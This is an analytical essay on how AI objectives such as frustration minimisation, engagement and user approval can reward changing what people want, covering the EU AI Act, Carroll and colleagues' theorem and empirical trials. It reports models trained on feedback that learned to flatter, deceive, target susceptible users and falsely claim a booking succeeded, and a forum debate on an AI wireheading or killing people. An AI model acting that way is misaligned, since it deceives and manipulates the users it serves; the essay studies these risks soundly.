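Legislators have had to choose among these features. Article 5 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, now bans nine practices. The European Commission's *AI Act*, a public guide to the law, lists harmful manipulation and deception first, and that ban has applied since February 2025. The newest ban, which covers apps that produce fake nude images, took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

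The Commission has also published guidelines on how it interprets the earlier bans. It approved a draft on 4 February 2025, but under the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2025), the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption, once all the language versions were ready. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) is listed with the date 29 July 2025. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means.

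The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* lists the conditions that must all hold for the manipulation ban to apply. Someone must market or use an AI system that employs subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The techniques must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a decision they otherwise would not have made. The distorted behaviour must cause significant harm to someone, or be reasonably likely to. A companion ban covers systems that exploit vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation, and it also requires distorted behaviour and significant harm.

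A lasting change of desire is therefore not enough. The guidelines extend subliminal techniques to include those that influence how people form values and opinions, so changing someone's values is a legally recognised way to distort a decision. But the other conditions still apply. Suppose a careers chatbot tells Clara invented stories about miserable doctors until she no longer wants to study medicine. If she then withdraws an application that would have succeeded, she has made a decision she would not otherwise have made, and the lost earnings might count as significant economic harm. If no medical school would have accepted her, it is hard to identify a harm.

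Psychological harm also counts, and the guidelines consider how long a harm lasts and whether it can be reversed. The European Commission's *Recital 29*, in the Act's preamble, adds harms that build up over time. These provisions help people whom a system has left anxious or addicted, but they do less for someone it has left content, because the more completely a system has changed what she wants, the less distress she can cite as harm.

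The ban covers effects as well as aims, so good intentions are not a defence if significant harm follows. But Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) suggests that the guidelines could be read as permitting manipulation that a person is unaware of when nobody intends harm, for instance when it is meant to benefit her. On that reading, a chatbot that secretly rid Clara of a hopeless ambition and left her happier at the office might be legal.

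## Why a machine that minimizes frustration gains by changing people

Changing people's desires can be a machine's best strategy even if nobody programmed it to do so, as long as its score improves when desires change and its actions can change them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell warned of this for machines meant to serve human preferences. In *If We Succeed* (2022), he noted that preferences change with experience, so a machine might gradually mold them to be "easier to satisfy". He compared this to how culture and propaganda already shape people to fit existing power structures.

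### How many days it takes to pay off

The frustration score describes a single moment, so a machine that acts over time needs a total. Suppose it adds up Clara's score day by day, counting only the preferences she has that day, and tries to keep the total low. It has already got her into medical school, and she still lives in her home town, but nothing will make her taller. The lowest frustration it can achieve by satisfying her preferences is therefore 2 a day.

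The machine could instead alter Clara so that she has no unmet preferences. Suppose this adds 100 to the total, because for some weeks she is confused and can do little of what she wants, and adds nothing afterwards. Service adds 2 a day, so it reaches 100 after 50 days. From day 51 alteration has the lower total, and after a year the totals are 730 for service and 100 for alteration. A machine that counts the whole year should alter her on the first day, because each day of service before the alteration adds another 2.

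Let *u* be a person's daily frustration when the machine serves their existing desires as well as it can, *a* their daily frustration after the machine changes those desires, and *c* the one-off frustration that the change causes. If *u* is greater than *a*, changing the desires produces less total frustration than serving them once the number of days exceeds *c* / (*u* − *a*).

| Daily frustration with the best service | Daily frustration after alteration | One-off cost | Alteration breaks even after |
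|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 100 | 50 days |
| 2 | 0 | 1,000 | 500 days |
| 2 | 1 | 100 | 100 days |
| 0.1 | 0 | 100 | 1,000 days |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | half a day |
| 0 | 0 | 100 | never |

A machine that counts only the next 30 days would leave Clara as she is, since service would add 60 and alteration 100. Giving less weight to later days can have a similar effect. If each day counts 3 per cent less than the day before, even endless service adds up to about 67, which is still less than 100. At 2 per cent the two options are equal, and at 1 per cent service adds up to 200, so the machine would alter her.

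A short horizon doesn't deter the machine from changing people if influencing them takes little effort. When the effort is 1, the drop in frustration on the first day is enough to offset it. The effort needed is also likely to fall with practice, and a method of persuasion that took years to develop could then work on millions of people.

The frustration caused by changing Clara is a one-off only if her objections don't outlast the change. If H, her wish that nobody interfere with her ambitions, also covers her wish to be taller, then altering her adds 4 to the daily frustration from then on, twice what it removes, unless the machine deletes H as well.

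The original desires might also return. If the machine has to repeat the procedure once a year, the cost averages about 0.27 a day, still far below the 2 a day for service, but if it has to do so every month, the average rises above 3 and service is better.

Satisfying people's desires will probably never remove all frustration for everyone. A parent whose daughter drowned can't have her back, and two people who want the same job can't both have it. Better medicine and more wealth would reduce the frustration that remains, but over a long enough period even a small amount of continuing frustration adds up to more than the fixed amount that changing people would cause.

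### A model in which the judge can change

Researchers usually describe an AI system's task as a Markov decision process, which consists of the states the world can be in, the actions available, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward function that gives each step a number. The system chooses actions using a rule called a policy, and a policy is best if it earns the highest expected total reward. The reward function is supposed to represent what people want, and it stays fixed.

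*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) drops the assumption that a person's reward function stays fixed. In its model, a person's cognitive state includes whatever affects her evaluations, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each cognitive state has its own reward function. The AI system's actions can change the world, the person's cognitive state or both, so an action can change the standard by which she judges the next one.

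The designer then has to choose whose evaluation counts. One natural choice is to score each step by the reward function the person has at that step, and add up the scores. Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward. They argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error, already optimize something close to it, because each click or view reflects what the user is like at the time.

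Under one definition, an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy under it makes the person's reward function develop differently than it would have if the system had done nothing. This definition includes changes that are only side effects of pursuing the objective.

In their main example, an AI system chooses at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist at the next step, while doing nothing returns him to his natural state. In his natural state, Bob rates a step without the content +10 and a step with it −100. As a conspiracy theorist, he rates a step with the content +100 and a step without it −100. Bob starts in his natural state, so he always rates the first exposure −100.

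| Number of steps | Total if the system never shows the content | Total if it always does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Over three or more steps, the best policy under real-time reward is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him one. But no policy is best by the standards of both the original Bob and the later one. The original Bob wants the system never to show him conspiracy content, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, while the later Bob wants it always to show him that content, even if he stops being one.

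Carroll and colleagues point out that the original Bob and the later Bob could outbid each other without end. If the original Bob understood that the change would last for years, perhaps he should object more strongly and rate the first exposure at −10,000. But the later Bob could then raise his own ratings in reply.

The same numbers fit a case that many people will find less troubling. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want, but once she has more energy she is glad of the nudges and wants them to continue even when she is tired. Since her case has the same mathematical structure as Bob's, we can use the calculation to tell when a machine gains by influencing someone, but not whether the influence is acceptable.

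### When influence pays in the long run

Bob's case is a single numerical example, but Carroll and colleagues also prove a general result, their Theorem 1, for a class of simple cases. These cases have finitely many states and actions, and no randomness. The person has two possible reward functions, an original and an altered one. Only a particular action, taken in a state the system can reach, switches the person to the altered one, and the change is permanent.

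The theorem compares two average rewards per step over an endless future. The first is what some policy earns once the person has changed, and the second is the most any policy can earn without ever changing her. If the first exceeds the second by more than some positive ε, real-time reward creates an incentive for influence whenever the horizon is long enough.

The proof works much like the 50-day example. The system needs some fixed number of steps to reach the point where it can change the person, and it may lose reward on the way. That loss is finite, so it doesn't affect the long-run average. The advantage afterwards grows by more than ε per step on average, so it eventually outweighs the loss. Because there are finitely many policies to compare, influence beats every policy that leaves the person alone once the horizon is long enough.

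The theorem doesn't cover Bob, because he returns to his natural state whenever the system does nothing, but influencing him still yields more reward. The condition about long-run averages does matter, though. In another of the paper's examples, leaving the person alone gives a reward of 1 per step. Influence gives −10 in each of the first two steps, then 9 in the third, and 1 less in each step after that. Influence is better over horizons of 6 to 15 steps but worse from 16 steps onwards, because the altered person becomes steadily harder to please.

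### Applying the theorem to frustration

Carroll and colleagues don't discuss antifrustrationism, but their theorem can be applied to it. Suppose the reward at each step is minus the person's frustration score. The maximum reward is then zero, which the system receives whenever she has no unmet preferences. If the system can bring her to that state and keep her there, the average reward after influence is zero, the best possible.

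Without influence, the system's highest achievable average is minus the frustration that service can't remove, which for Clara is −2. The averages therefore differ by 2, so the theorem's condition holds for any ε below 2. The same reasoning applies to anyone who would otherwise have some lasting frustration, however small. In the cases the theorem covers, a machine that minimizes frustration over a long enough horizon has an incentive to influence people whenever influence can leave them with no unmet preferences and service can't.

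If service could also bring Clara's score to zero, fulfilling her preferences would tie with deleting them in the long run, and the condition would fail. The condition would also fail if influence could only reduce her frustration to 3 a day. For most objectives, someone would have to find out what an altered person's life would be like before applying the theorem. When the objective is to minimize frustration, much of the answer is known in advance, because a person who wants nothing has a score of zero whatever happens around her. She also can't become harder to please unless she develops new wants.

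The result also avoids an objection to Bob's case. Real-time reward adds the scores of someone's earlier and later selves, and many philosophers and economists doubt that such scores share a scale. Perhaps 100 from Bob the conspiracy theorist is worth less than 10 from Bob as he was. But a frustration of zero stays zero under any conversion between scales.

The theorem describes the best policies, not what an actual system will learn to do. Real people have more than two possible sets of preferences, and they sometimes recover old ones. It is also an empirical question whether any system could remove someone's unmet preferences without creating new ones.

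### What a symmetric machine would do instead

A machine that maximizes satisfied minus frustrated preferences would raise its score by deleting Clara's wish to be taller, but it would raise it more by giving her strong new desires for things she already has. Suppose making either change lowers the score by 100. Deleting the wish then adds 2 a day, which makes up the loss in 50 days. Implanting a desire of strength 10 adds 10 a day and makes up the loss in 10 days, while a desire of strength 100 does so in one day.

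If Clara had everything she wanted, a frustration-minimizing machine would gain nothing by changing her, but a symmetric machine could always gain by adding another satisfied desire.

An example in an appendix to Carroll and colleagues' paper shows how far objectives of this kind can depart from what a person wants. In her original state, the person gives a step without influence a score of 5 and one with influence a score of 0. In her altered state, she gives them 25 and 20. Because both scores are higher in the altered state, real-time reward favours influencing her at every step except the last, even though she prefers to be left alone in both states.

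The result would reverse if the machine instead counted shortfalls, measuring how far each step falls below the best score that the person, as she then is, could give. Leaving her alone has a shortfall of 0 in either state and influencing her has a shortfall of 5, so the machine would leave her alone. This fits St Jules's argument that antifrustrationism overrides people's interests less than symmetric views do, but the result depends on there being no frustration for the machine to remove.

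### Lowering complaints without lowering frustration

Frustration can't be measured directly, so in practice a machine would have to rely on signs of it, such as complaints or poor ratings. If Clara's university judges a student-support system by the number of complaints, the system can solve her problem or get her to stop minding it. It can also make the complaint form so tiresome that she gives up, resigned but as frustrated as ever.

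Carroll and colleagues describe a similar risk in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots. People compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind they prefer. Because people judge an answer after reading it, a model may win their approval by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information. A user who doesn't know the chatbot has hidden a mistake may be pleased with an answer that doesn't give her what she wanted.

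Better measurement would help here. An inspector could interview students who hadn't complained, or check whether the answers were correct. But better measurement would not help against deleting desires, because the inspector would find that Clara really had stopped wanting what she lacked.

Carroll and colleagues open their paper with an example. A woman with health problems asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. In training, the assistant has learned that soothing people's worries about their health leads to more satisfaction than continually encouraging better habits. So it soothes her worries, she goes back to fast food, and she ends up truly satisfied. A survey of her satisfaction would show no problem, though she might have been horrified by this result when she first asked for help.

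### Whether the machine would alter people or kill them

Death also removes a person's unmet preferences. In *‘Effective Altruism’ as utilitarian equivocation*, a forum thread about the ethics of charity, participants argued over whether such a machine would kill people or change their desires. This came up after one participant worried that utilitarians would remake people into robots that cared only about helping each other. Another suggested minimizing frustrated preferences rather than maximizing satisfied ones, so that newly created preferences could not override those people already have.

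A critic replied that minimizing frustration would favour destroying the universe, since that would end all frustration. Someone else thought that forcibly "wireheading" everyone, altering their brains so that nothing frustrated them, would surely be easier. They argued that an AI designed to minimize frustration would prefer this to killing, because killing leaves other people injured, frightened or in mourning. The reply was that the machine could wirehead everyone and then kill them, since nobody would be left to mourn and killing people takes less work than keeping them alive.

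Under the rule that only existing preferences count, this answer is hard to fault. Altered people and dead people both score zero, but altered people need food and care, and their old desires might return, so the machine would favor killing. A participant objected that people strongly prefer to go on living, and killing would frustrate that preference. Another replied that this preference comes largely from the good things in life, so people who no longer cared about those things would presumably care less about living too. The machine could also directly delete the wish to live before killing anyone.

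Another participant thought that most versions of the theory keep counting a strong preference forever once it exists. On that view, destroying the universe leaves all those preferences frustrated and makes them even harder to satisfy. This removes the incentive to kill or wirehead people, but the machine could still gain by preventing new wants from forming. It might discourage people from having children, or bring children up to want very little.

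Some participants took the discussion as a reason to reject the theory. One rejected it because it ranks a world without people above the world as it is. An antifrustrationist who accepts Fehige's pessimism may agree with that ranking, but a designer can't dismiss the objection so easily, because a machine built to produce the highest-ranked outcome would act on the ranking.

### Objections to the argument

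An organisation might well reward a system for fewer complaints or higher satisfaction over several years, which could unintentionally give the system an incentive to change what people want. This could happen even if nobody builds a machine to minimize frustration by any means. No company is likely to ask for one, and no one knows how to add up the strengths of people's desires. Some organisations might create the incentive deliberately. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that systems which learn what individual users want could gradually shift those wants in commercially or politically valuable directions. A company with too few appointments or refunds to offer would benefit if its customers came to want fewer of them.

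Another objection is that a machine would be unsure what people want, and that its uncertainty would restrain it. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) reports Russell's view that machines will stay safe if we build them to be unsure what we prefer, so that they have to turn to us to find out. In what Russell calls an assistance game, a person knows the reward function and a robot must maximize it without knowing what it is. The robot learns from what the person does and says. Under suitable assumptions it has no incentive to stop her switching it off, and it generally avoids changing things whose value to her it doesn't know.

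By contrast, a machine that minimizes frustration has more reason to remove Clara's preferences the less it knows about them. Suppose it knows that she wants to study either medicine or law, with strength 5, but considers the two equally likely and can get her a place in only one. If it has to choose now, serving her leaves an expected frustration score of 2.5 a day. Deleting the ambition brings the score to zero whichever subject she wanted.

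Russell's proposal involves a deeper uncertainty about whether people want a low frustration score at all. A machine with that uncertainty might well leave Clara's desires alone or ask her first, but it would no longer simply minimize frustration. Even then, Russell lists changing preferences among the unsolved problems, since it is unclear whether the machine should serve a person as she is in 2022, as she will be in 2035 or some average of the two. The difficulty doesn't come only from ignorance, because the incentive remains even when Carroll and colleagues assume that the system knows every reward function a person could have and how its actions would change them.

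The last objection is that many other objectives create the same incentive, so it is unfair to blame this one. The premise is true. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, algorithms that choose social media posts to maximize clicks will learn to make people more predictable in what they click on. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes a recommender that optimizes for immediate enjoyment and so shows more and more short, fast, highly stimulating content. It notes that such a system can change what people want as an unintended by-product.

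Each objective favours a different kind of person. A system that maximizes clicks needs people who keep clicking, and a symmetric machine needs people with strong desires that it can satisfy. Both would do worse by their own objectives if their users stopped wanting things, but a machine that minimizes frustration would not, even if Clara no longer cared about medicine, her home town or anything else.

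## Measured effects of AI systems on what people want

There are no reports of a company deploying an AI system trained to minimize preference frustration. The evidence on how AI systems affect what people want comes from systems with related aims, mainly engagement and approval. This evidence can show whether recommendations and conversations change people's preferences, but not how a system built to reduce frustration would affect a person's preferences.

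Many of the studies also measure something other than preferences. Suppose Clara talks to a chatbot about medicine every evening for a month. She might come to believe that doctors are badly paid, stop filling in application forms, or feel more cheerful, but still want to study medicine as much as ever.

### Experiments with simulated users

The first experiments used simulated people. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) represented each user's preference and each item of content as directions on a circle. The closer the two directions were, the more the user valued the item. At each of ten steps, the recommender offered a list, the user usually picked something that suited her, and her preference then shifted slightly. The shifts followed an economic theory in which people partly choose their own preferences.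 Users weighed what suited them now against what they expected the system to keep showing them, so they tended to come to want what was on offer, rather like Elster's character planners.

All the users started with similar preferences. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning to maximize engagement over the whole sequence moved those preferences far from where they began and concentrated them around one point. A recommender that optimized only for the next choice had the same effect, but much more weakly. With random recommendations, preferences stayed more spread out and drifted in the opposite direction.

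The researchers then scored the content that users chose against three sets of preferences: those users had at the time, those they started with, and those they would have developed under random recommendations, a rough stand-in for natural change. They also trained a recommender on all three scores at once, which penalized it for shifting preferences.

| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences under random recommendations | Sum |
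|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Reinforcement learning with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The first recommender scored 35 per cent worse than the second, which scored 40 per cent worse than the third. Users did best under the first recommender as measured by their current preferences, but what it gave them had slightly negative value by the preferences they had started with.

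The percentages depend heavily on the scoring, because two of the three standards penalize departures from a baseline and the third recommender was trained on the same sum. Carroll and colleagues also made simulated users more predictable in some parts of the circle, so that a recommender would gain by steering them there, and they acknowledge that this is not true of all real settings. The simulation therefore shows what can happen if people adapt in this way, but it does not measure how much real users adapt.

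In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. The models learned to flatter and deceive users, and to encourage harmful habits, when this earned better ratings. Even when only 2 per cent of users rewarded such treatment, a model learned to recognize them and behaved normally with everyone else. Extra safety training and filtering helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

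One group of tasks resembles the choice between satisfying a preference and removing it. A user wanted to book a ticket, the booking tool failed, and users gave poor ratings when told about the failure. One response the assistant learned was to claim that the booking had gone through, which leaves the user's preference frustrated. Another was to cast doubt on the trip, for instance by mentioning the weather at the destination. If that works, the user no longer wants the ticket that the assistant couldn't get. Nobody had programmed this response, but the users were simulated, so the experiment doesn't measure how many real travellers would lose interest.

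### How much answers change without AI

People often change their answers even when no AI system has tried to influence them. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people to decide which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They analysed answers from 404 people who completed three to five sessions within about two weeks. Each session contained 60 comparisons, including six that appeared twice in every session. On average, participants departed from their usual answer to a repeated comparison 6 to 20 per cent of the time, and did so more often when each patient had several points in their favour.

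Some of this may have been real change. Many participants came to rely more on the one or two factors they thought most important, perhaps because they had worked out what they believed or because they were tired. Others kept changing how much weight they gave to each factor. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell a considered change of mind from a lapse of attention by looking at choices alone.

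Researchers can still detect small effects of AI in large randomized trials despite this instability, because random changes mostly cancel out in a group's average and a comparison group reveals any general drift. But concluding that a particular person's preferences have changed because she gave a different answer the second time is risky.

### Wanting a companion more and liking it less

Psychologists distinguish liking an experience, which is the pleasure it gives, from wanting it, which is the drive to seek it out. The two usually go together, but a person with an addiction can want something without liking it. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that tested whether this happens with AI companions. The 2,028 participants, all adults in the United Kingdom, talked to a chatbot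 for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the internal activations of one language model to make five versions, from cold and formal to very warm, and randomly assigned participants to them. The warmer versions expressed simulated emotion and acted as if they were building a friendship.

Participants' liking for the warm versions faded. They rated these versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale after the first conversation, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Wanting did not fade in the same way. People with warm versions reported an average of 6 points more sadness when conversations ended over the month, and the difference grew. At the end, they were also 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future (95 per cent confidence interval 3.2 to 8.5), after adjusting for their initial inclination. Talking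 about emotional topics instead of politics raised this inclination by 7.5 points.

The inclination to seek companionship is the trial's most direct measure of a preference. The researchers also recorded other kinds of change:

- **Mood:** warm versions improved people's mood by about 2.5 points right after a conversation, but the benefit shrank over the month. They had no detectable effect on longer-term emotional or social health.
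- **Belief:** people who talked to warm versions became more inclined to think that AI systems are conscious, by about 5 points.
- **Behaviour:** at the end, 44 per cent of participants took extra time to say goodbye to the chatbot. Overall, warm versions did not produce significantly more goodbyes than cold ones.

Kirk and colleagues also found that 23 per cent of individual participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Some of them would probably have shown this pattern by chance, because people's answers vary anyway. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative. About one more person developed the pattern for every 23 who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, and about one more for every 11 if they also talked about emotional topics rather than politics.

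This is a mild version of Parfit's addictive drug. When the trial ends and the chatbot is gone, anyone who still wants to talk to it has a frustrated preference she didn't have before.

People can also become more inclined to talk to an ordinary chatbot that hasn't been adjusted to seem warm. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) worked with OpenAI on a trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Before and after the trial, participants said whether they would choose to talk to an AI about personal issues and, separately, whether they would choose a human. The share choosing AI rose from 25.4 to 31.9 per cent, while the share choosing a human fell from 82.1 to 76.5 per cent. Both changes were small (*d* = 0.12).

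The topic of conversation made a large difference. Among people assigned to personal topics, the share choosing AI rose from 31.6 to 43.2 per cent, and among those free to discuss anything it rose from 24.9 to 34.4 per cent. It hardly changed among those assigned to impersonal topics. Since the researchers assigned topics at random, a general shift over time is unlikely to explain the result. But some of the 2,539 people who enrolled dropped out, and those who disliked the daily conversations may have been more likely to do so. The trial also didn't check whom participants actually turned to when they had a problem.

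In two experiments with 944 people in the final analysis, Shi and colleagues found a larger shift right after one five-minute chat about an emotional experience. Of the people assigned to talk to an AI, 70.1 per cent chose AI over a human stranger for their next chat, compared with 45.5 per cent of those assigned to a stranger. The shift occurred even among people who had originally asked for a human.

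After talking to the AI, participants also believed it offered much more emotional support than they had expected (*d* = 0.91). This looks like learning in Elster's sense, like Clara's summer on the hospital ward. People may have wanted to feel understood all along and discovered another way to feel that way. If only intrinsic preferences count, perhaps none of the relevant ones changed.

### Flattering assistants

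In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. Those assigned an AI had 12 conversations with it about personal problems over three weeks.

People usually preferred to take such problems to close friends and family. This preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the group using the flattering AI than in the group using the neutral one (*d* = 0.19). The difference appeared early and lasted throughout the three weeks. The flattered group was also slightly less satisfied with its social interactions (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7, *d* = 0.20), but spent about as much time with other people as the neutral group did.

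Behaviour didn't change on that measure, but satisfaction and the preference about advice did. The drop in satisfaction may mean people had come to expect more from their friends. If so, the flattering AI would have increased their frustration by making them want a kind of attention their friends weren't giving them. But the researchers measured how satisfied people felt, not what they expected, so this is only one possible explanation.

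In a separate experiment with 592 people, those who had just talked to the flattering AI felt more strongly that they had discussed their problem enough (*d* = 0.26). The frustration score would be the same whether the conversation gave them what they wanted or only made them stop wanting to talk to a friend.

When 500 participants tried all three styles, 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the flattering AI. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, also found that people liked flattering AI in two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives. Those who talked to a flattering AI became about one point more convinced, on a seven-point scale, that they were in the right, and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the AI's answers more highly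 and were more willing to use it again.

These are changes in belief and intention after one session. Someone who becomes convinced she did nothing wrong has less reason to apologize, even if she wants the friendship as much as before. The result is worrying for the friendship, but it doesn't show that her preferences changed.

### Values and moral judgements

Few experiments have examined people's broader values. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) had 200 American adults advise strangers on real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when a partner would rather stay. Some first discussed the dilemma for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend anything. The others read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.

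Immediately after the conversation, participants who had chatted with AI gave personal values, especially ones such as achievement and power, more weight relative to social values. The shift was 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale (*d* = 0.37 to 0.51), depending on the model. After one more dilemma without AI, the difference had almost disappeared. Since the session usually took about half an hour, the conversation probably affected which values people had in mind rather than what they cared about in general.

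A chatbot designed to persuade seems to have a longer-lasting effect. According to *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), people's moral judgements moved in the direction the chatbot argued for and were still shifted two weeks later. On an index of proportional change, the average at two weeks was 0.158 after the persuasive chatbot and 0.030 after a neutral one (*d* = 0.41).

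The evidence is thin. The follow-up analysis included only about 45 people, excluded two outliers and only just reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.043). The reported index also covers only moral judgements, which aren't quite preferences, although someone who comes to judge a lie more harshly will often want people to tell fewer lies.

### What real conversations reveal

Trials last a few weeks and mostly involve paid participants. Records of ordinary use avoid this problem, but researchers can't assign people to conversations at random. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for signs that users had come to hold false beliefs, made value judgements that weren't really their own, or acted against their values.

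Sharma and colleagues found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations (roughly 720) and of distorted actions in 0.018 per cent (roughly 270). They detected no distorted value judgements. They regard these figures as a probable lower bound, because people often don't return to a conversation to report what happened next.

The method is especially likely to miss changes in values. It relies partly on signs of regret, such as a user wishing she had trusted her own intuition. If a chatbot had completely changed what she cared about, she would feel no regret. Her old preferences might be visible in earlier conversations, but the analysis treated each conversation separately.

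In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of such distortions received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This fits the simulations by Williams and colleagues, but it doesn't show that training on ratings caused the behaviour.

### How long the changes last

A preference that lasts while people use a system may disappear when they stop. The table shows when researchers last measured the outcome closest to a preference.

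| Study | Closest measure | Last measured | Difference at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues, month of use | Inclination to seek AI companionship | At the end of the month | Yes |
| Kirk and colleagues, one conversation | The same | A month after the conversation | None detected |
| Shi and colleagues, 28-day trial | Choosing AI for personal issues | At the end of the trial | Yes |
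| Ibrahim and colleagues, three-week trial | Preference for advice from AI or from friends and family | During the three weeks | Yes |
| Rahman and colleagues | Personal versus social values | One task later | Almost none |
| *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* | Moral judgements | Two weeks after the conversation | Yes |

The month-long trials are good evidence that regular use changes whom people want to talk to, at least while they are using the AI. Only the small persuasion study found a difference well after contact ended, and it measured moral judgements. None of these studies shows a lasting change in something people want for its own sake.

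The preferences that shifted in the longer trials also moved towards something the AI could provide, namely its company or advice, as one would expect from systems built to engage or please people. None of the trials tested whether a chatbot could get people to give up an ambition like Clara's. The nearest case is the simulated booking assistant, which learned to talk users out of trips it couldn't book.

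## Objectives meant to remove the incentive to change preferences

The simulated booking assistant learned to discourage users from taking their trips because they rated it after it had influenced them. A designer could try to prevent this by scoring the assistant on the preferences users had before the conversation, or on those they would have developed without it. In their 2024 paper on changing reward functions, Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either still rewards some undesirable influence or rules out too much help.

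They write the objectives as rewards to maximize, but we can also write them as frustration to minimize. Let *F*(*p*, *x*) be the frustration score of a situation *x* judged by a set of preferences *p*. At step *t* the person has preferences *p*ₜ and is in situation *x*ₜ. Let *n*ₜ be the preferences she would have had at that step if the machine had done nothing.

| Whose preferences count | What the machine minimizes |
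|---|---|
| Her current ones | *F*(*p*ₜ, *x*ₜ), added up over all steps |
| Her final ones | *F*(*p*, *x*ₜ), added up, where *p* is what she wants at the end |
| Her initial ones | *F*(*p*₀, *x*ₜ), added up |
| Her natural ones | *F*(*n*ₜ, *x*ₜ), added up |
| One privileged set | *F*(*q*, *x*ₜ), added up, where *q* is a set the designer has picked as correct |
| Her current ones, with influence forbidden | *F*(*p*ₜ, *x*ₜ), added up, using only plans that keep *p*ₜ the same as *n*ₜ |
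| Her current ones, one step ahead | *F*(*p*ₜ, *x*ₜ) for the next step alone |
| Those of every version of her | No single total: by the standards of every set of preferences she could come to have, the plan must do at least as well as inaction |

### Ten years of Clara's ambition

Suppose a machine plans for the next ten years and considers only Clara's wish to study medicine. If the machine left the wish alone, it would stay at strength 5 for four years and then fade to 2. Each year's score uses the preferences she has when that year starts.

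| What the machine does | Current | Final | Initial | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32 | 20 | 50 | 32 |
| Gets her into medicine at once, for all ten years | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deletes the wish during year one | 5 | 0 | 50 | 32 |
| Deletes the wish at the end of year ten | 32 | 0 | 50 | 32 |

Judging by current preferences, the rule covered by Carroll and colleagues' theorem, rewards a machine for deleting preferences early. Judging by final preferences is worse. A machine could ignore Clara for ten years, delete her ambition on the last evening and receive a perfect score for the whole decade. The rule has a reasonable motive, since people often understand their lives better in hindsight, but hindsight is reliable only if the process that produced it was sound. Carroll and colleagues point out that under the final-preference rule, a machine gains by turning Bob into a conspiracy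 theorist even if it has only one step to do it in.

If the score is measured against Clara's initial or natural preferences, deleting her desire does not lower it. The only way to lower it is to get her into medicine, as most people would hope.

However, deletion scores exactly the same as leaving her alone under these two rules, so a machine that happened to wear down her ambition while doing something else would have no reason to be more careful. Counting H, her wish that nobody interfere with the ambition, would break the tie by adding 4 for every year after a deletion. But the model of Carroll and colleagues can't directly include such a wish, because its reward functions score situations and actions, not the change from one reward function to another.

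The privileged rule lets a designer include wishes a person doesn't have. Jayamma's wish for equal pay could count at full strength even if years at the brick kiln had made her stop wanting it. The best-known candidate for a privileged set is Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to go by what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster" and were more the people they wished to be. Nobody can put a person into that state and ask her, so the designer has to guess what she would say. In Jayamma's case, that guess would determine whether her wage counts as a problem.

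### How fixed preferences lock people in

Suppose the machine is scored by Clara's initial preferences and gets her into medicine, but after four years she wants to leave and teach. By her initial preferences, every year outside medicine adds 5 to the score, and her new wish to teach doesn't count. The machine therefore has an incentive to talk her out of leaving. The preferences that set its score are fixed, but it still gains by influencing her current preferences because they affect what she does.

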